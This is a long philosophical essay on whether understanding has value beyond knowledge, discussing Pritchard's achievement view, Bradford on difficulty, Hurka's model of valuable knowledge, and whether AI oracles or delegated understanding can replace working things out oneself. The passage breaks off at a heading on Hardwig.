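Berit Brogaard thinks that Kvanvig makes understanding look better than knowledge by comparing understanding a subject with knowing a single fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she points out that people can also know a subject. Knowing chemistry takes a coherent set of beliefs, just as understanding it does, whereas knowing that water contains hydrogen does not. The difference Kvanvig relies on therefore disappears when he compares understanding a subject with knowing one. Grimm says that if understanding is a kind of knowledge, asking why it is worth more than knowledge is like asking why jogging is worth more than exercise.

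Others who link understanding closely to knowledge have tried to say what kind of knowledge it involves. Paulina Sliwa argues that knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. Khalifa measures a person's understanding by how close it comes to giving the benefits of knowing a good, correct explanation. Christoph Kelp holds that someone understands a subject perfectly when she knows everything about it and her knowledge is as well connected as it could be.

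Defenders of understanding can accept most of this. The officer in the house fire still has something the child lacks, whatever anyone calls it, so the objection doesn't show that understanding lacks final value. The objection matters because, if the officer only has a larger stock of facts, a machine that told people enough truths might give them everything that understanding gives.

Kelp has an example that seems to support this. He imagines someone who knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but who never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He thinks she would understand everything. One reply is that she may be able to draw inferences without ever doing so, as a pianist who has stopped playing may still be able to play. If she really couldn't draw an inference, it is much less clear that she would understand. Carroll's Tortoise also accepts that the conclusion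 follows, but doesn't draw it. Philosophers who think that understanding consists in abilities will say that knowing every fact isn't enough, so Kelp's example probably won't change their minds.

Kelp's own account also makes it harder for a machine to supply understanding than the example suggests. He requires a person's beliefs to rest on one another in a way that reflects what she knows about how the facts explain and support one another. Someone who accepts ten thousand statements about gases from a machine believes each of them for the same reason, that it came from the machine. Even if some of the statements describe how the others explain one another, her beliefs don't yet depend on one another in that way. She would have to base her belief that the tyre gets harder on her beliefs about heat and pressure.

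Grimm's own account leads to a similar conclusion. He thinks that understanding is knowledge of causes, but that this knowledge is more like an ability than like knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Carter and Pritchard in which an expert guitarist tells an amateur how to play a tricky riff. The amateur now knows on good authority that this is the way to play it, and is better off than before. But he may still be unable to play it, and being able to would be more valuable. If understanding is like that ability, it can be a kind of knowledge and still require more than hearing and believing enough truths.

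Even so, a person who only wants to hear the riff can put on a recording. The amateur's ability is valuable for its own sake only if it is good for him to play the riff himself even when a recording would sound just as good. Pritchard makes a similar claim about understanding, arguing that it is valuable for its own sake because it is an achievement.

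## The view that the value lies in working things out oneself

Pritchard's argument about understanding starts from a claim about success in general. People succeed at some things through their own ability and at others through luck or someone else's help, and he counts a success as an achievement only if it comes from the person's own ability. Pritchard (2008), in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value*, defends the conclusion that understanding is distinctively valuable and knowledge is not. His reasoning has three steps:

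1. Achievements are valuable for their own sake, other things being equal.
2. Understanding why something is so is always a cognitive achievement.
3. So understanding why something is so is valuable for its own sake, other things being equal.

To support the claim about achievements, Pritchard asks people to imagine choosing between merely succeeding at something and succeeding in a way that is an achievement, with no practical difference between them. He thinks they would prefer the achievement and would be right to. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, grants this for the sake of argument. Most people probably do have the preference, but whether they are right is less clear. In ordinary life, someone who succeeds through ability can usually succeed again, and people may carry the preference over to Pritchard's case, where he has ruled out that advantage.

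### Success because of ability

Suppose an archer shoots skilfully and hits the target. Her hit is an achievement. If one gust of wind blows her arrow off course and another happens to blow it back, she still hits the target, but not *because* of her skill. And if a novice hits the target while an expert steadies his arm and corrects his aim, most of the credit belongs to the expert.

Several philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and John Greco, think knowledge is an achievement in this sense. On their view, a person knows something when she believes the truth because of her own intellectual ability. This would solve the Meno problem, since knowledge would be better than true opinion just as a skilful hit is better than a lucky one.

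Jennifer Lackey's example of a visitor to Chicago is a problem for them. The visitor gets off a train, wants to find the Sears Tower, and asks the first adult she sees. The passer-by, who knows the area, gives her correct directions. She now seems to know the way, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if people can't gain knowledge like this, they know far less than they think. The visitor deserves some credit, because she wouldn't have asked just anyone or accepted just any answer. But she has the right answer mainly because the passer-by knows Chicago, so her knowledge is not her own achievement. Someone who asks a reliable AI system for directions is in much the same position.

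Pritchard concludes that these philosophers were right about the value of achievement but wrong to look for it in knowledge. The child in the house fire example knows the cause without understanding it, and also got the answer from someone else. Pritchard takes this as a sign that understanding and achievement go together.

Pritchard also thinks achievement and understanding can both survive a kind of luck that destroys knowledge. If an archer happens to aim at the only target on the range without an invisible force field in front of it, her hit is still an achievement. Similarly, he thinks the reader who happened to take the one sound book from a shelf of worthless ones gains understanding but not knowledge. This part of his case is weaker. In one study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more than 80 per cent of participants said people in cases like this do have knowledge.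 And as Whiting says, even if understanding tolerates the same luck as achievement, it doesn't follow that understanding is always an achievement.

### Understanding that comes easily

Pritchard doesn't think every success through ability has final value. Someone who looks out of the window at night and sees that it is dark has used her abilities, but her success hardly seems worth having for its own sake. He therefore says that the achievements that matter involve either overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant level of ability. An expert who grasps a new explanation in seconds still qualifies, because grasping it that quickly takes great ability.

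Whiting objects that people often understand things without meeting either condition. A gardener walks past his failing lettuces, sees slugs on them, and understands why they are failing. A father sees his son knock over a glass of milk and understands why there is milk on the floor. He doesn't even have to infer the cause, because he watched it happen. If Pritchard says this takes significant ability, his standard excludes almost nothing. If he says it doesn't, some understanding is not an achievement.

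Whiting also doubts that great ability is enough. When Tiger Woods casually sinks his hundredth long putt in a row, he shows great skill but may no longer feel that he has achieved anything, because the putt is no longer a challenge.

In *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, Carter and Gordon argue that Pritchard wrongly assumes that anyone who gains understanding without a struggle must be unusually skilled, like a professional golfer who makes a hard shot look easy. Understanding can also come easily because the matter is simple. A person may only need to notice that someone has unplugged a tumble-dryer to work out why it has stopped, whereas she would need a great deal of mathematics to work out why M-theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics, needs eleven dimensions.

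Pritchard could deny that the owner of the tumble-dryer really understands why it stopped. Carter and Gordon reply that people would then lack much of the understanding they ordinarily think they have. Pritchard could also say that all achievements have some final value but easy ones have very little, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on behalf of those who think knowledge is an achievement. This is more plausible, since the tumble-dryer case doesn't show that easy understanding is worthless. But Pritchard would have to give up his stricter standard and accept that seeing that it is dark outside has a little final value too.

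Carter and Gordon think that rich understanding of a whole subject is valuable for its own sake. They compare a novice fire officer, who learned to recognize faulty wiring in his first days of training, with a scientist who has studied the wiring, photographs of the flames and the chemistry of the site. Both understand why a house burned down, but the scientist also understands combustion and can answer many questions that the novice can't. On their view, understanding why something is so seems valuable for its own sake only when this broader understanding lies behind it.

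As evidence, they say that people get satisfaction from understanding broad subjects, admire others who understand them, and prefer such understanding to a collection of facts. The usefulness of such understanding could explain all of this. Their proposal also places the value in the understanding rather than in the work of reaching it, so it may not matter how the scientist came by a rich understanding of combustion.

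Another of Whiting's examples is closer to getting explanations from a machine. The gardener hasn't seen the slugs, but his son tells him that they are eating the lettuces. The gardener now understands why the lettuces are failing, but his son did the work. The gardener seems to deserve no more credit than the novice archer did. Whiting denies that the result is a joint achievement, because the son had already reached the understanding alone and his father simply took advantage of it.

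A defender of Pritchard could point out that the father drew on what he already knew about slugs. That explains why he gets more from his son's remark than the child in the house fire gets from hearing about the wiring. But he may have picked up his beliefs about slugs without effort, so they needn't be an achievement either. Pritchard's argument seems to cover understanding that people work for and leave out much ordinary understanding.

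### The search and the possession

Whiting also objects that, even if understanding always took hard work, an achievement could explain at most why it is good to *come to* understand something, not why it is good to understand it afterwards. Climbing Everest is a great achievement, but it doesn't follow that sitting on the summit is valuable. Similarly, making the world's largest rubber-band ball might be an achievement even though the ball itself has little value.

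One reply is that a person's understanding, like Princess Diana's dress, might have extra final value because of its history. Whiting can answer that the maker of the rubber-band ball also has an impressive history, yet holding the record doesn't seem valuable in itself. A better reply may be that a person who understands the tides uses her ability again whenever she explains them or works out a new case, which makes understanding unlike sitting on a summit. But explaining the tides for the hundredth time may be as easy for her as the hundredth putt was for Woods. On this reply, most of the value would still come from the times she has to work something out.

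In *Eine Duplik* (1778), written during a dispute about the Gospels, the German dramatist and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing says that a person's worth lies in the sincere effort to reach the truth, not in possessing it. He thinks searching enlarges our powers, while possession makes us idle and proud. He imagines God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the drive to search for it, on the condition that Lessing will always be mistaken. Lessing says he would humbly choose the left.

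Few people would go that far. Someone who searches forever and is always mistaken never understands anything. On Pritchard's account, such a person never achieves anything either, because an achievement is a success. Lessing's remark about our powers also suggests that searching may be good partly for its effects. Pritchard makes a similar point about AI in an interview with the philosopher Aaron James. He says that AI can produce an essay for a student, but that reading, reasoning and arguing develop good intellectual character, which will degrade if people stop doing them. Whether that happens is a question for experiments. If it does, working things out is valuable in the way exercise is valuable for health, but that doesn't show that it is also valuable for its own sake.

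### Bradford on difficulty

In her book *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford tries to show that it is. Summarizing her theory in *Featured Philosop-her*, Bradford (2016) describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product.

An achievement's product need not be worth anything. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay's first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. Going up by helicopter would have been too easy to count as one. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

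Competence matters because people can beat long odds by luck. In an example from *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), someone who buys a winning lottery ticket brings about a very unlikely result without exercising any skill. Bradford allows for some luck. The development of penicillin involved a good deal of it, but she still credits the scientists because they also acted competently.

People usually try to avoid difficulty, but Bradford uses perfectionism to explain how it can make something better. Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising central human capacities. Reason is the usual example of such a capacity, and she adds the will. A difficult task exercises the will because it takes effort, and doing it competently exercises reason. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also thinks the two are worth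 more when people use them together. A man who holds up a heavy weight for an hour and then solves an easy crossword has exercised both, but he has achieved less than he would have by putting the same effort into a hard proof.

The review gives an example that fits the oracle well, in which one person writes a dissertation and another gains the same knowledge by taking a magic pill. Only the writer can be proud of having obtained the knowledge through her own effort. If Bradford is right, the writer's life contains something good that the pill could not have given her, even if the two understand the subject equally well.

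Bradford's theory doesn't support Pritchard's claim that all understanding is an achievement. The gardener who notices the slugs makes no effort, so on her view his understanding isn't an achievement. She also denies that knowledge is an achievement, because achievements require competence and competence requires knowledge, so knowledge would require itself. Pritchard may face a similar problem. A student has to understand some mathematics before she can competently prove anything, and she can't have reached all of that earlier understanding through competent work.

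The reviewer raises a different difficulty, about talent, with the example of a poet who writes superb short poems in effortless bursts of inspiration. On Bradford's account, her poems don't seem to be achievements, because she hardly uses her will. Bradford could count them as achievements by comparison with what other writers would have to do to produce them, but the reviewer points out that the value was supposed to come from actually exercising the will. The same problem arises with two students who prove the same theorem, one in an afternoon and the other in an exhausting month. If both are equally competent, Bradford seems committed to saying that the slower student achieved more, though many mathematicians would be more impressed by the quicker one. Bradford could reply that they are admiring the quicker student's talent, and that a person can be more talented without having done more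 with her own powers.

Bradford's view also partly supports Lessing's, because she counts a failed attempt as an achievement if it was difficult and competently made. A mathematician who spends ten years on a proof that turns out to have a gap may still have achieved a great deal. Her view may not extend to Lessing's seeker, since it is doubtful that someone who is always wrong is competent.

### Proving a theorem again

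Suppose a machine proved a theorem about networks last year and the proof is public. One student hears that the theorem is true, avoids reading the proof, and finds her own after six weeks. Another spends two days reading the machine's proof. What does the first student have that the second lacks?

Someone who works out the proof of a theorem about networks probably understands the theorem much better than someone who has only checked that each line follows from earlier ones. The person who worked it out had to choose every step, so she knows what each is for. She may also have tried to prove the theorem for networks of every size, found a small network for which it fails, and so learned why it applies only to large ones.

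But a good reader also asks why the theorem leaves out small networks, and he can look for the exception himself. By the end of the two days he may be able to explain the proof in his own words, adapt it to similar theorems, and say where it would break down if an assumption changed. He then has the same abilities she has, including all those on Hills's list.

Pritchard (2016), in *Seeing It for Oneself*, compares this kind of understanding with perception. He thinks it is better to see something first-hand than to hear about it from someone else, and that a person with a correct and detailed enough explanation of how a cause produced its effect has, intellectually, seen it for herself. The comparison favours both students, because the careful reader also sees for himself why the theorem is true, even though the machine showed him where to look. Someone who has only heard that a machine proved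 the theorem misses out on this.

So the first student differs from a good enough reader mainly in having found the proof herself. On Bradford's theory, hers is the greater achievement because it took more effort, although reading a hard proof can be an achievement too. She has probably also learned something about how to look for proofs, which could help her with a theorem that nobody has proved yet. That is a good, though instrumental, reason to set such exercises.

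If she had proved the theorem before the machine did, her work would have been more useful, because other people would have learned the theorem from her. It would probably have been harder too. She knew from the machine's result that there was a proof to find, whereas someone who works on an open conjecture may spend years trying to prove a false statement.

To see whether being first matters in itself, we can remove both differences. Suppose she had never heard of the machine's proof, and it appeared the day before she finished. If the machine had taken two days longer, she would have been first, but her six weeks of work would have been the same. Nothing in Bradford's theory makes it a greater achievement in either case.

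The history of mathematics gives some support to this view. Srinivasa Ramanujan, working in India with few books, rediscovered many results that European mathematicians already had. G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, later estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. The rediscoveries gave mathematicians no new theorems, but they are good evidence of how much Ramanujan could do alone.

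Someone persuaded by the example of Diana's dress may reply that being first is the right sort of history to add value. People do prize the first ascent of Everest above the thousandth, though perhaps partly because it was harder, since later climbers know that the summit can be reached. But if being first has value beyond the difficulty, people will lose that value wherever machines get there before them, and they can't recover it by working harder.

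### Automation and the achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, worry about a similar loss in the workplace. They argue that achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful and that AI opens up "achievement gaps", in which something good happens but no person seems to deserve the credit. A biologist who gets a protein's structure from an AI model, for example, may be more like Lackey's visitor than like the archer. The term "achievement gap" adapts an older idea in the ethics of technology, the responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person seems to be to blame.

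Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that this claim is ambiguous, since it could mean that automation will create some achievement gaps or that it will leave people with fewer opportunities for achievement at work overall. Scripter disputes the second, stronger claim, because automation can also give people more opportunities to do meaningful work. The biologist who might once have spent a year finding the structure of one protein can now try to explain how a hundred of them interact. Another reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens the value of work but argues that the talk of gaps is less worrying because that talk rests on several conceptual ambiguities.

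Scripter's point is good as long as machines leave some of the harder tasks to people. It would be less reassuring if AI became better than people at all the core tasks of science, as Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument. The biologist could still try to explain how the proteins interact, but her employer would have little reason to pay her for it.

The Go grandmaster Lee Sedol gave up professional play, and Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* reports that he blamed programs such as AlphaGo, which beat him in 2016, for sapping his will to play at a high level. The paper asks whether superhuman AI undermines the value of human achievements. On Bradford's theory it shouldn't, because beating a strong human player takes as much effort and skill as it did before AlphaGo, just as forklifts haven't made weightlifting any easier. Lee did lose the chance to be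 the best player, human or machine, which mattered to him. And although the machines haven't made human achievements less valuable, people will achieve less if the machines discourage them from trying.

### Choosing difficulty

People who carry on without the machine's help choose a difficulty they could avoid, which can seem artificial. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants to get a ball into a hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because otherwise she couldn't play golf. By this definition, the student who refuses to look at the machine's proof is playing a game. Suits also imagines a Utopia where people have everything they need and nothing left to discover. He argues that they would spend their time playing games, and that anyone there who did science would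 be playing too.

In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka argues that playing games can be good for its own sake, so calling the student's work a game doesn't make it worthless. One source of a game's value is the difficulty its rules create. Players also accept the rules because they want that difficulty, and Hurka thinks choosing a good activity for the feature that makes it good adds further value. If he is right, the student's proof may be worth slightly more because she chose to do it the hard way.

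Bradford finds more evidence in hobbies. People bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better, and she thinks what people do in their free time shows what they consider worth doing for its own sake. Climbers still go up Everest on foot, although a pilot landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005. But people may choose these activities because they enjoy them, so hobbies are only weak evidence that difficulty has final value. Bradford also has to explain why people shouldn't start washing all their clothes by hand, since that would be very difficult. She answers that they have more valuable achievements to pursue. She adds that duties to others often matter more than achievement, so a doctor shouldn't refuse a machine's correct diagnosis just so that she can work it out herself.

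Still, the work becomes optional once AI can do it. Before an AI proved the theorem, a mathematician who wanted to know whether it was true had to work it out. Now she has a reason to do that only if she wants to work it out herself. She may feel that she has lost something, even if the work is just as absorbing as before.

The comparison with games also raises a problem for the view that the value of understanding lies only in working things out. If proving a theorem is good only because it takes effort and skill, a hard game of chess could be just as good. A mathematician could then give up mathematics for chess, never understand another theorem, and be no worse off. Anyone who thinks she would be missing something has to explain what understanding adds to her life besides the work of reaching it.

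## The view that understanding is part of a good life

The mathematician would miss out on something if she gave up proofs for chess. A simple explanation is that understanding is itself one of the things that make a life go well, like friendship and pleasure.

Perfectionists count understanding as part of a good life because it exercises reason. Other philosophers defend an objective-list theory, which says that certain things improve a person's life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Many of their lists include knowledge, and some of these philosophers clearly mean understanding.

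### Aristotle on inquiring and knowing

Aristotle begins the *Metaphysics* by saying that all human beings by nature desire to know. His evidence is that people enjoy seeing even when it serves no practical purpose. He considers someone who knows why a remedy works wiser than someone who knows only from experience that it works, though he admits that people with experience but no theory often do better in practice than people who know only the theory. He also thinks that the sciences that serve neither need nor pleasure arose only where people had free time, as mathematics did among the priests of Egypt.

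In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the best human activity is contemplation, by which he means something like holding in mind truths one already understands. People love it for its own sake, he says, because it produces nothing beyond the contemplation itself. He also thinks that people who know spend their time more pleasantly than those still inquiring. He prefers having the truth to searching for it, unlike Lessing, who would have chosen the search. A student who came to understand a theorem by reading a machine's proof could still contemplate it.

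Aristotle supports this ranking with the idea that what is good for a living thing depends on its characteristic activity, which for humans is the use of reason. Bernard Williams objected that humans also stand out from other animals by killing things for fun, so being characteristic of humans can't be enough to make an activity good. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thought happiness consists in contemplation alone. Most modern philosophers who follow him on the value of understanding claim only that it is one good among several.

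### Hurka on general truths

If understanding is good for people, some of it must be better than the rest. In lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024), whose defence of games came up in the last section, proposed a way to rank it. He starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's remark that knowing general principles is worth more than knowing isolated facts, and that the more a principle can explain, the more it is worth knowing.

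Hurka thinks that Ross treated two kinds of generality as one. The first is how much of the world a truth covers. The number of blades of grass on a lawn concerns one place at one time, whereas a law of motion concerns every object everywhere. The second is how many other truths a person has used the truth to explain. Biologists who spend years studying a single pond know about a very small part of the world, but they may be able to explain a great deal about it, such as how water temperature affects each species. Hurka suspects that the second kind matters more.

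He illustrates it with a deliberately crude model. Each truth a person knows is worth one unit, plus one more for every other truth the person has used it to explain. If someone knows *n* truths and has used the *i*th to explain *eᵢ* others, the total is

$$V = n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

Three people who each know seven truths can then have very different totals:

| What the person knows | Calculation | Total |
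|---|---|---|
| Seven truths with no connections between them | 7 × 1 | 7 |
| One truth that explains the other six directly | 7 + (6 × 1) | 13 |
| One truth that explains two others, each of which explains two more | 7 + (2 × 3) + (4 × 1) | 17 |

Newton's theory of gravity fits the last row. It explains why bodies near the ground fall with a steady acceleration and why the planets move as Kepler described. The steady acceleration explains why a dropped stone falls four times as far in twice the time, and why a thrown ball follows a curve. Kepler's laws explain why Mars takes longer than the earth to go round the sun, and why the earth moves fastest in January, when it is nearest the sun. A pupil who had memorized these seven truths without connecting them would have seven units, and one who could explain each from those above it would have seventeen.

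The exact numbers don't matter to Hurka. He would also give more credit for explaining varied truths than similar ones, and for precise knowledge, such as knowing that falling bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared rather than somewhere between 8 and 12. But the model shows how two people can know the same facts and one of them be much better off. He thinks understanding is an especially valuable form of knowledge, and sees no need to treat it as something else, because the value of a whole can be greater than the sum of the values of its parts.

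The model also allows for mistakes. Suppose the pupil's theory at the top is false, but she has good evidence that it is true and that it explains the rest. Hurka suggests giving justified false beliefs half the usual value, so the top is worth 3.5 units instead of 7 and her total falls to 13.5. If she also lacks good evidence, the top adds nothing, but she keeps the ten units below it. That seems about right for the many scientists who explained a good deal correctly but were wrong about the most basic theory in their field.

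Hurka argues that grasping connections between truths makes a life better partly because the mind then matches more of reality. This is close to Grimm's argument about mirroring and depends on the same assumption. Hurka also says that connecting truths exercises rational powers that other animals lack. In *Perfectionism* (1993) he based the value of knowledge on human nature in this way, but in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics* (2014) he doubts that the best explanations of human behaviour would pick out all and only the properties worth developing. He now prefers to value knowledge on its own, which brings him close to the objective-list theorists.

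### Knowledge on lists of goods

The name "objective list theory" comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's examples of what might be on such a list include knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of true beauty. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists "knowledge of important matters" along with friendship, autonomy and significant achievement. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, lists "meaningful knowledge" and argues that people's considered judgements support such a list.

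In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross asks readers to compare two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, where pleasure goes to the virtuous to the same extent. The only difference is that people in one understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thinks nobody could doubt that this universe is better. Many people will agree, though it is hard to be sure they have set aside everything else that such understanding would normally bring. Even if Ross is right that the universe is better, that doesn't yet show that anyone's life in it is better.

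The legal philosopher John Finnis tries to avoid relying on intuitions of this kind. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he argues that denying the good of knowledge is self-defeating. A sceptic who seriously says that knowledge is not worth having for its own sake is offering her statement as true, and as worth saying because it is true. She therefore treats truth as a good, which is what she denies. Her statement conflicts with her act of asserting it, as "I am not speaking" does when said aloud, though the statement itself is not a contradiction.

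The sceptic can fairly reply that she is speaking up to stop people from wasting years on useless inquiries, so she cares whether her statement is true only because of what will happen if people believe it. Even if Finnis could answer this, his argument is about truth rather than understanding, and an oracle supplies plenty of truth. He would have to add that a serious sceptic also wants her listeners to see *why* she is right. She could again give a practical reason, since people who see why are harder to talk out of her view.

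Critics also complain that lists are arbitrary, because nothing explains why they include knowledge but not being tall. Fletcher tries to answer this objection in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*. A common reply is that every theory has to leave something unexplained. Hedonists, who say that only pleasure is good for people, have a list with one item and can't say much about why pleasure is on it.

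A more troubling objection is that something can hardly be good for a person who doesn't care about it. Someone might come to understand thermodynamics unwillingly and get nothing from it. Fletcher claims that an objective list theory can accommodate a powerful motivation for its main rival, the desire theory. Parfit suggested a compromise, that the good for people lies in both having things such as knowledge and strongly wanting them. This is plausible in the thermodynamics case, but it shares the desire theory's difficulty with people who stop caring about explanations.

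### The experience machine

Defenders of objective lists often appeal to a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Hurka says life on the machine is lacking largely because the person has false beliefs about her place in the world and achieves none of the goals she thinks she is achieving.

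In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about three quarters said they wouldn't enter the experience machine and about one in eight said they would. But people may refuse because they prefer the life they already have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been on such a machine all along, and then asked whether they would leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, a little under half chose to stay. When he told them they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Contact with reality mattered to many of them, but most would give it up to avoid a bad enough life.

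The experience machine is also poor evidence that understanding in particular is part of a good life. A mathematician on the machine who seemed to work through a sound proof would really understand it, because the proof would be just as valid there. But she would lack ordinary knowledge of where she is and whom she is talking to. People who rely on an oracle are in nearly the opposite position, since they may have only true beliefs about their surroundings and understand none of them. So a person could refuse the machine and still see nothing wrong with living by the oracle's answers.

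### Trivial truths

Like veritism, this view has trouble with pointless truths, since it seems to imply that a person could improve her life by counting grains of sand. Hurka recalls that when he interviewed unsuccessfully for a post at Harvard, with Nozick among the interviewers, someone asked whether it is good in itself to know how many grains there are on the beach at Coney Island. He admits that his answer wasn't as good as it might have been.

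He now answers that such knowledge has very small value, so anyone who worked to get it would almost always miss something better. Others would say that knowledge has no value at all below some threshold of importance. Hurka objects that a vast number of truths just below the threshold would then be worth less together than a single truth just above it.

Small values add up, so enough facts about sand might outweigh physics. Hurka suggests a way to avoid this in discussing how to count what a person knows. He would sort truths into kinds and let each further truth of the same kind add less than the one before. If facts about single grains all belong to one kind, a person who has recorded a million of them gains almost nothing from the next million. Hurka accepts that these kinds aren't given by nature, and that the sorting reflects a judgement that it is better to know a variety of things.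 A critic could fairly say that this judgement is now what prevents facts about sand from outweighing physics.

*Commodious Knowledge* considers a person's knowledge as a whole rather than single items of knowledge, and argues that a good life for us is one "rich enough in knowledge". A good life could require a lot of knowledge even if not every additional fact would improve it, just as it could require friends even if not every additional friend would.

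Understanding can be trivial too, as when someone understands why a feather drifted left and not right. In Hurka's model, such understanding is worth little because it explains only one small fact. Grimm similarly argues that weighty facts may seem worth knowing partly because they could explain so much else. If he is right, people who rank knowledge by its importance are often ranking it by how much understanding it would bring.

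### Good lives with little theory

Many people live well without much interest in how the world works. A woman might bring up her children lovingly, run a good bakery, have close friends, and never wonder why the planets move as they do. It would be strange to tell her that her life had gone badly.

A list theorist can accept that a life short of understanding may still be good, because it can be rich in other goods. Hurka says achievement is only one good among others and that pleasure or knowledge can sometimes outweigh it. Knowledge, too, can presumably be outweighed. Some philosophers make a stronger claim. Rybko (2016), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Virtue*, argues that people need understanding in order to flourish, because without it they can't engage richly with the world, with others or with themselves. This is believable only if understanding includes the everyday kind. The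 baker understands her children, her customers and her dough, and a person who understood nothing of that sort would be badly off.

But even the weaker claim may look self-serving. Philosophers spend their lives trying to understand things, and Aristotle concluded that the philosopher's life is the best one. This is a reason to be suspicious of the judgements that philosophers report, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

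Hurka can meet part of the charge because his main measure doesn't depend on subject matter. People can have valuable understanding of a friend's personality, car engines or the pop music of the 1960s if they can use some of what they know to explain a lot of the rest. He also rejects Aristotle's view that the best knowledge is knowledge of the best things, and he counts success in sport and business as good in itself. His other measure, how much of the world a truth covers, favours the physicist over the mechanic. But he says the extra value of wider coverage must diminish and have an upper bound, since otherwise one law of physics would be worth incredibly more than any particular fact. He also suggests that understanding oneself, and by extension one's own community and species, may have extra value.

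### Understanding when nobody needs it

A list theorist thinks understanding would be good for people even if it had no use. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a world in which nearly everything people learn might be useless. Bostrom supposes that technology has solved all practical problems, so nobody has to work, and argues that many leisure activities would lose their point too. For instance, people who study in order to know something could have machines change their brains to give them that knowledge instead.

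Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People would have pleasure, rich experience, activities they do for their own sake, and purposes they set themselves or receive from others. They could also have understanding, if that belongs on an objective list of what makes a life good. Nobody would need to study, but a person who grasped the theory of gravity would benefit from understanding it as much as she would today. Aristotle would say that she now had the leisure to enjoy it.

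Anyone who agrees with Lessing or Bradford will object that people who have their understanding installed have overcome no difficulty. Those who care about understanding itself may instead worry that installing true beliefs wouldn't be enough. Hurka says that knowledge requires believing something because of the evidence for it, and he sees little value in a mind that is merely reliable, as a thermometer is. By that standard, the machine would also have to leave people able to see the evidence and to use some of the beliefs to explain others.

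Some philosophers think that activities lose much of their value when they contribute nothing to the future. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people would find many of their activities pointless if they learned that humanity would soon die out. Hurka finds this wildly exaggerated. He agrees that carrying on a tradition for later generations has value, but says he would keep playing golf and doing philosophy even if humanity had only thirty years left. If he is right, a person in Bostrom's utopia could have good reason to think about the stars even though nobody will ever need her conclusions.

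Experiments give some evidence that people want explanations they can't use. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) found that people spent scarce tokens or put up with a delay to see the answers to trivia questions that made them curious. Johnny King Lau and colleagues (2020) showed people videos of magic tricks and offered them a gamble in which they could learn how the trick worked if they won but faced an electric shock if they lost. The more curious people were about a trick, the more likely they were to gamble.

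The magic tricks are the better evidence, because the secret of a trick explains what the viewer saw, while the answer to a trivia question is usually just a fact. But people may take the gamble mainly to stop the discomfort of not knowing. Neither experiment tested whether people thought their lives would go worse without explanations, so the results are much stronger evidence that people want useless understanding than that it is good for them.

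### Good for a person or good for humanity

Ross's two universes leave open whether understanding is good for each person who has it, or whether it is good that humanity has it, even if hardly anyone does. Thomas Nagel describes the second view in an essay that Hurka quotes. Nagel says many people think it is important to make fundamental advances in mathematics or astronomy even if very few people come to understand them and they have no practical effect.

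On Nagel's view, once one mathematician had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, humanity had proved it, and a second person's proof would not add to that success. It also doesn't matter who proves it first. Hurka notes that nobody thinks this way about pleasure, since it would be odd to care that someone, somewhere, had enjoyed a particular intense sensation. He gives Nagel's view some weight as an addition, but thinks perfectionists should care mainly that each person leads a good life.

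The two claims support different policies. If humanity's understanding matters, governments have a reason to pay for research that only a few specialists will ever follow. Hurka adds that this usually means supporting many researchers, because one person can rarely make much progress alone. If each person's understanding matters, the money should go to schools. He thinks this explains why schools teach physics and biology to pupils who will never use them at work. In his view, those pupils live better lives if they know why objects fall and how natural selection produced the species around them.

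The claims also have different implications in a solved world. Humanity can discover evolution only once, and after enough centuries there may be no discoveries that big left to make. But every child is born without understanding any of it, so there would always be people who could benefit from learning to understand it. Someone who cares only that humanity understands doesn't have this reason to teach the child, as long as a few people still know why evolution happens.

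## The view that others, or machines, can understand on our behalf

Delegated understanding means relying on someone or something else to understand a thing instead of understanding it oneself. If a few biologists know why evolution happens, perhaps nobody else needs to. People already live this way with most subjects. A woman flying to see her sister relies on engineers to understand the engines, meteorologists to understand the storm ahead, and pharmacologists to understand the tablet she took for her headache. Defenders of delegated understanding say that it has served people well and that relying on a machine would only extend the practice.

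### Hardwig and the physics paper

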